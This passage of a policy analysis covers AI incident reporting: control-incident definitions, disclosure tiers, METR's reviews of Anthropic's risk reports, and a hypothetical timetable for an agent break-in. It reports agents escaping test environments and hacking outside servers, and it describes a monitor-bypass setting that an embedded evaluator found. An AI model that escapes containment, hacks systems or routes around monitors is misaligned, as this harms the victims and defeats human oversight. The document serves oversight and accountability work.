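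*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a broader reporting requirement with a shorter deadline. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would set out its argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency measures and demand the information it needed to find the cause.

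If Larkfield had claimed that its filters block instructions for toxins, the jailbreak would be reportable under this scheme whether or not anyone was hurt. Tying the threshold to a company's own claims avoids the need to list every possible harm in advance. But it would also reward companies for making vague claims, which are hard for an incident to weaken, and many frameworks are already vague.

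### The Frontier Model Forum's case against broad triggers

The Frontier Model Forum made the opposing case in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. It worries about excessive reports and about discouraging voluntary sharing, and it also argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. One company might report every blocked attempt to leave a test environment while another reports only successful ones. Comparing their totals would then make the more careful reporter look like the more dangerous company. The Forum wants specific definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, and it wants the companies that would have to report to help write them.

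This is a good argument for clear wording, but not for choosing narrow rules over broad ones. California's threshold is narrow, yet people could still argue for weeks about whether an event "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent gained administrator access to a system outside its task would be broader in most respects and much easier to apply.

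The Forum also warns that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies must give a root cause they may not yet have found. Anthropic's hasty first explanation of its break-ins supports this, since the company later withdrew much of it. A regulator can avoid the problem by asking for the facts quickly and the explanation later, as the European code does. SB 53 also lets a developer amend a report when it learns more.

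The Forum's strongest point is that a duty to report doesn't give agencies staff who can read the reports and act on them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number at over 80. An agency could easily handle 80 reports in four months, but there could be far more near misses, because a single company may run millions of tests. The agency would need analysts to sort the near-miss reports, as NASA has for pilots' reports.

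The Forum's objections are more relevant to how a duty to report near misses should be designed than to whether there should be one. They would be stronger if private sharing among the Forum's members had caught the summer's problems early, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The October guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

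The agencies define a control incident as an AI agent breaching its limits, which can be implicit, without being told to by its operator or an attacker. It counts even if nobody is harmed and nobody outside is affected, and it can happen during development, testing or use. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment or move machinery it was supposed to leave alone.

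The agencies count an event as a near miss if it carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. Under these definitions, the takeover of OpenAI's server was by itself a full control incident. It would have been a near miss if a monitor had stopped the agents just before they gained control.

In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents a little differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the press release might leave out events that stayed within its own network, such as the server takeover, though the guidance clearly includes them.

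If someone hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the instruction does not count as the main cause of a control incident. This exclusion makes sense for engineers, who need to know whether a model misbehaved without prompting or somebody tricked it, but the Mitiga executive calls it a blind spot for businesses that use agents. If an agent leaks a hospital's records, the hospital will want to know about the leak even if an attacker caused it.

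### Telling victims, government and the public

The last three practices deal with reporting. National Law Review gives a detailed summary of them.

Under Practice 8, the developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those whose systems the agents used only to reach someone else's. It should share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident at those organisations, and pass on lessons to others involved in building and testing the model. In Anthropic's first three cases, these would include Irregular, the company that built the tests. The guidance does not address legal privilege, so a company's lawyers may still object to handing over transcripts that could later appear in a lawsuit against it.

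Late notice can leave victims without evidence. According to the Mitiga executive, companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. He reports that OpenAI told Australia about a break-in 84 days after it happened, which would leave such a company six days to save its records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, by which time logs kept for 90 days would be gone. Mitiga sells security services, so he has an interest in making victims worry, but any company that deletes its logs after 90 days would face this problem.

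He also complains that the guidance is written for AI developers, although the victims of the incidents were not training or testing AI agents at the time. This is mostly fair, but the agencies also ask developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would help a victim that notices an attack before the developer does.

Under Practice 9, which covers government, developers should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily report what they know about control incidents and near misses to specialist AI centers at NIST and the NSA. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it got into. That would give the agencies the kind of information that short state reports leave out.

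The legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA is mostly not yet in force. A law that Congress passed in 2022 will require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. Nobody outside the government yet knows which organisations the final rule will cover. If it covered power companies but not AI developers, CISA might learn of an attack by an AI agent only from the victim. A Senate bill would separately require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

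Summaries of practice 10, on telling the public, differ on when developers should share information. National Law Review says "when and where required", which would add little to existing law. The Vanguard USA says developers should share details where appropriate and as early as feasible. A Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), also says "where appropriate", and adds that developers should publish the measures they took and any lessons useful to the rest of the industry. Its subheading calls notifying the authorities mandatory, but the guidance is voluntary.

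The second version fits a voluntary document better. It would encourage developers to publish repairs and lessons that the state laws do not require them to disclose, but let each company decide what was appropriate. OpenAI could have followed it and still waited until August to reveal the warnings its staff had seen in May and June.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If Larkfield's agents broke into a business and Larkfield failed to warn it, the business's lawyers could cite practice 8 and ask why Larkfield had ignored it. This is a prediction by lawyers who advise companies on these matters, and no court is known to have used the guidance this way.

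New York's new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. The October guidance would be an odd substitute for a 72-hour deadline, because companies are not legally required to follow it.

According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, examine how organisations should share technical evidence about AI incidents, and set up a group where they can exchange lessons. The plan has no deadlines. The agencies also list a common way to score incident severity as future work. Until one exists, lawmakers who want to require reports only of serious control incidents will have to define "serious" themselves.

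### The Paris commitments

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in a remote meeting to support the Paris call for AI safety and security. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while BetaKit counted ten companies among the backers. The call remained open to new supporters, which may explain the difference.

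According to the French presidency, developers promised to give information about known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The promises are voluntary, and the announcement gave no timetable or penalties for companies that break them.

The directory could be useful because test results are scattered across system cards that companies write in different ways. A hospital choosing between two models could look up both in one place. But the results might not be comparable. If one company gave its model 10 attempts at each task and another gave its model 100, the second model could look more dangerous just because it had more attempts. The directory would need to include the test conditions as well as the scores.

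If each company decides which of its results are too sensitive to publish, the most worrying results are the most likely to be missing, sometimes for good reasons. A directory of every test, including those with withheld results, would at least show readers what was missing. Governments may not agree on such details quickly. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

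## Which information could go to which audience, and when?

Laws and guidance leave AI companies much choice about what to publish, what to share privately, and when. A company can write versions with different amounts of detail for different audiences, publish some facts later than others, let an outsider check what it cuts, or bring evaluators into its offices and let them publish their conclusions.

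### Tiers of detail

In a tiered system, a company decides how much detail each audience gets, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for biology tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for models that a company uses in its own research and operations, whether or not it also sells them. System cards can miss these models because companies usually write the cards for a release, and some models, such as OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack, are never released.

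The researchers would have companies publish general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or to trusted evaluators such as METR:

| Subject | Public | Regulators or trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests, broad differences from the models on sale, and, after a short delay, how the internal models relate to those models | The same relationships without the delay, exact computing power given to internal models |
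| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | Which parts of the training process use the models, how much they do without human steering |
| Safeguards | How the company trains models to behave well, a general account of monitoring | Designs of particular monitors, weaknesses that stress tests found |
| Governance | Summary of banned uses, staff rules and how often the company reviews them | Which employees have access, details of audits |

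The paper suggests that companies that find the whole list too much start by reporting four things: what worrying behavior they monitor for and how they plan to respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

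Publishing can create risks even without human attackers. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. A misaligned model could also use published details of its safeguards to evade them. Both risks are reasons to publish a summary and share the details privately.

Charnock and colleagues let companies make the final decision about what is public and what is private, and tiers are most likely to fail at that step. Suppose human experts review only 40 percent of the changes to Larkfield's training process. That figure would hardly help an attacker, but it could embarrass Larkfield. The researchers call this kind of information a priority but don't specify whether the public should see it, and they would generally share details about models' autonomy with trusted outsiders. Larkfield could therefore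 keep the figure private and still follow their advice.

They also suggest that evaluators could agree to keep a review confidential if it might expose poor internal processes. This might persuade a nervous company to accept a review and fix any problems found. But the public would then not see the findings that matter most for accountability.

Readers of a public summary also can't check it against the private version. The researchers accept this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That is a little optimistic, since a false statement only hurts a company if someone sees the evidence that contradicts it.

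### Delayed publication

A delay works best for information that becomes less dangerous or less valuable over time. For example, telling the public how a new internal model relates to older ones could alert competitors to a training run long before release. A few months later, the same fact may be of little use to them.

In software, the person who finds a flaw can publish it if the vendor takes too long. When a company investigates its own incident, outsiders may not know there is anything to publish, so the company can keep delaying. If it promises to publish after a fix, it may never do so, because some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. If it promises to publish by a set date, it may have to reveal an attack that still works.

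A company could combine the two by publishing 30 days after a repair, or on a set date if no repair has been made by then. If publication still seemed too dangerous on that date, the company would announce the reason and a new date. An outside evaluator who had known about the incident from the start could then tell the public whether the delay was justified.

Delayed information can also arrive too late to be useful. Customers gain little from a warning about a model they stopped using months ago, although a late account of the problem can still help people judge the company.

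### Redactions that an outsider checks

When a company cuts material from a public document, it can let an outsider read the full version and tell the public whether the cuts were fair. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and a review by METR. The report concluded that there was a very low but not zero risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

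For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review and some test data. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons for removing it were sound. METR also weighed Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency, and checked whether any of the redactions affected METR's disagreements with the report.

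METR told readers that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that they covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR thought the cuts were justified. It also identified the only withheld facts that mattered to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Claude Opus 4, and some differences between that model and Opus 4.1. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing and that METR had seen it.

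METR's questions may have been more valuable than its verdict on the cuts. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, and it managed to interview only one employee to check those answers.

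METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public version of that report had five cuts, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to protecting intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It accepted all five cuts as legitimate but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Most of the cuts therefore protected Anthropic's business, which isn't the reason people usually give for secrecy about AI risks.

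This time Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. Anthropic's check led METR to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between models. METR (2026) released its reviews of both the February and March drafts of Anthropic's report, so readers could compare them and see that Anthropic's revisions had resolved two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

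The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), exposed a limit of this method because the section it covered had no marked cuts to judge. Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR saw the survey questions and found that the most doubtful answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if everyone had chosen it, the true chance could have been 1 percent or 49 percent.

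Anthropic had also written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a serious sign of danger. METR (2026) published this criticism in May, although Anthropic again held a veto. An outsider who checked only the blacked-out passages would have missed these problems, because they were in Anthropic's summaries of evidence that the report never included.

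METR had more editorial freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information for it but had no right to approve the public report. However, any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had left after seeing a harsh private assessment. METR also noted cuts only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

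METR also admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each omission may have been fair, but an evaluator that hopes to work with a company again will more easily decide that a criticism is irrelevant.

### Evaluators inside the company

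An embedded evaluator works at a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in which a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could route an agent's traffic around the monitors entirely. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. Both problems would have been hard to find from the company's documents alone.

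An evaluator with this much access will see things the company wants to keep private, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what the evaluator can publish. The researchers compare four options:

| Option | What the public learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | The company faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | Which company, why and when | Readers may assume that the company passed |
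| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations, recommendations | Readers can't judge the evidence, and the company may press for the omission of a near miss |
| Detailed report | All of that, plus methods, evidence and open questions | It takes longer, may expose weaknesses, and cuts may remove evidence that readers need |

Some agreements might include an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as it disclosed the review's purpose and dates. This could persuade more companies to take part, but a company would be most likely to use the clause after a bad review.

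Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators and detailed reports at least every three months. Companies could remove sensitive information from the reports but not findings that were merely unfavorable, and the evaluator would keep control of the text. Each company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and by when. Serious problems that a company failed to address would be reported to its board or another oversight body. The researchers want evaluators to eventually be able to take the worst cases to the government.

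Anthropic has gone furthest towards this so far. In September, Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others did, and Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let the evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

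Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, and they can publish without its approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe the cuts and dispute them publicly. These terms are much better for readers than the veto Anthropic held in the spring.

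But they don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic has three levels of access, and organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. According to UA.News, OpenAI had only promised its version as of mid-October.

The most practical objection is that six evaluators are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. He would still rather have six evaluators than none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives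 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Embedded evaluators may also grow close to the people they assess, or hope to work for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company, and having colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation may be difficult because so few people are qualified. Bank examiners also have the backing of a regulator, while METR depends on an invitation that Anthropic could presumably withdraw.

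### One incident, step by step

Suppose that in March 2027, Larkfield's agents are taking a coding test when they use an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program to reach the internet. They log in to a payroll company's server with a password someone left online and copy some customer records. A monitor raises an alert on day 0. Larkfield stops the test and saves the logs, then discovers that an engineer dismissed a similar alert two weeks earlier.

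Larkfield could use this timetable, in which the maker of the file-transfer program releases a patch on day 40:

| Day | Sender and recipient | Content | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larkfield's security team to the payroll company | Which server and records, when, traces to look for, someone to phone | Confirming whose server it is |
| 1 | Larkfield's security team to the program's maker | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Checking that the flaw is real |
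| 2 | Larkfield's security team to other developers, through the Forum and directly | The program and version, signs of misuse, how to switch off the risky feature | Removing details that identify the victim |
| 3 | Larkfield's incident lead to the AI centers at NIST and the NSA, and to any authority the law requires | What the agents did, which systems they reached, what remains unknown | Separating facts from guesses |
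| 10 | Larkfield to the public | A short notice that the break-in happened and has stopped | Giving the payroll company time to secure its server and warn customers |
| 45 | Larkfield to the public, with a statement from its embedded evaluator | The cause, the dismissed alert and the changes made, without the flaw's details or the victim's name | Testing the explanation and checking the cuts |
| 70 | Larkfield and the program's maker to the public | Technical details of the flaw, edited logs of the agents' actions | Giving users 30 days to install the patch |

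The payroll company hears first because its customers' records are at risk and it may need to save its own logs. Other developers can search for the same activity without knowing why the agents misbehaved, so their alert needn't wait until the cause is known. The government gets a second report once Larkfield has found the cause.

The notice on day 10 describes what the agents did but not why, to avoid a hasty explanation like Anthropic's in July. By day 45, Larkfield has had time to test its explanation, and it has no security reason to leave out the dismissed alert. Its lawyers may object because the payroll company could sue, but that is a legal reason for secrecy, and the evaluator should be free to say so.

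If the program's maker had not released a patch, Larkfield could publish the details on day 91, which is 90 days after reporting the flaw. The agents' tendency to break out of tests is harder to deal with because no patch removes it. Larkfield could publish its general findings on day 45 and withhold, for say six months, the exact conditions that set off the behavior. The evaluator would then report publicly on whether the danger still justified withholding them.

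The timetable starts with an alert, so it does nothing for the victims of a break-in that the monitor misses, as in Anthropic's cases.

### Where the two sides agree

Nobody has surveyed supporters of openness and confidentiality on these choices, but their published positions overlap a good deal. Few people who want more openness ask companies to publish working attacks, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the public should normally see the main findings of safety tests. They disagree more about alarming results, near misses and who decides what to cut. This is one reasonable way to assign the material:

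| Material | Public | Private recipients | Both sides largely accept | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text by the day it takes effect | None needed | Publishing the framework | Whether outsiders should get time to object to changes |
| Internal playbook | Outline, with general criteria for stopping a test or model | Full text to evaluators, selected detection rules to developers, emergency contacts and shutdown steps to government | Keeping detection rules secret | How specific the public criteria should be |
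| Evaluation results | Main findings, general methods and limitations at release | Raw results and private questions to evaluators, dangerous abilities to government and developers once confirmed, product-specific results to affected customers | Keeping some test questions private | How much to publish when the results are alarming |
| Postmortem | Short notice within days, edited account within weeks, technical details after a fix or deadline | Immediate notice to affected parties, technical cause to developers, full account to government and evaluators | Warning victims early, withholding attack details until a fix | Near misses, managers' decisions, who approves the cuts, use in lawsuits |
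| Threat indicators | Attackers' tactics, totals of reports and repairs | Jailbreak text and technical traces to developers and evaluators, suspects' identities to government, warnings to affected parties | Keeping new working attacks private | How far to share beyond large developers, when to publish a weakness that has no complete fix |
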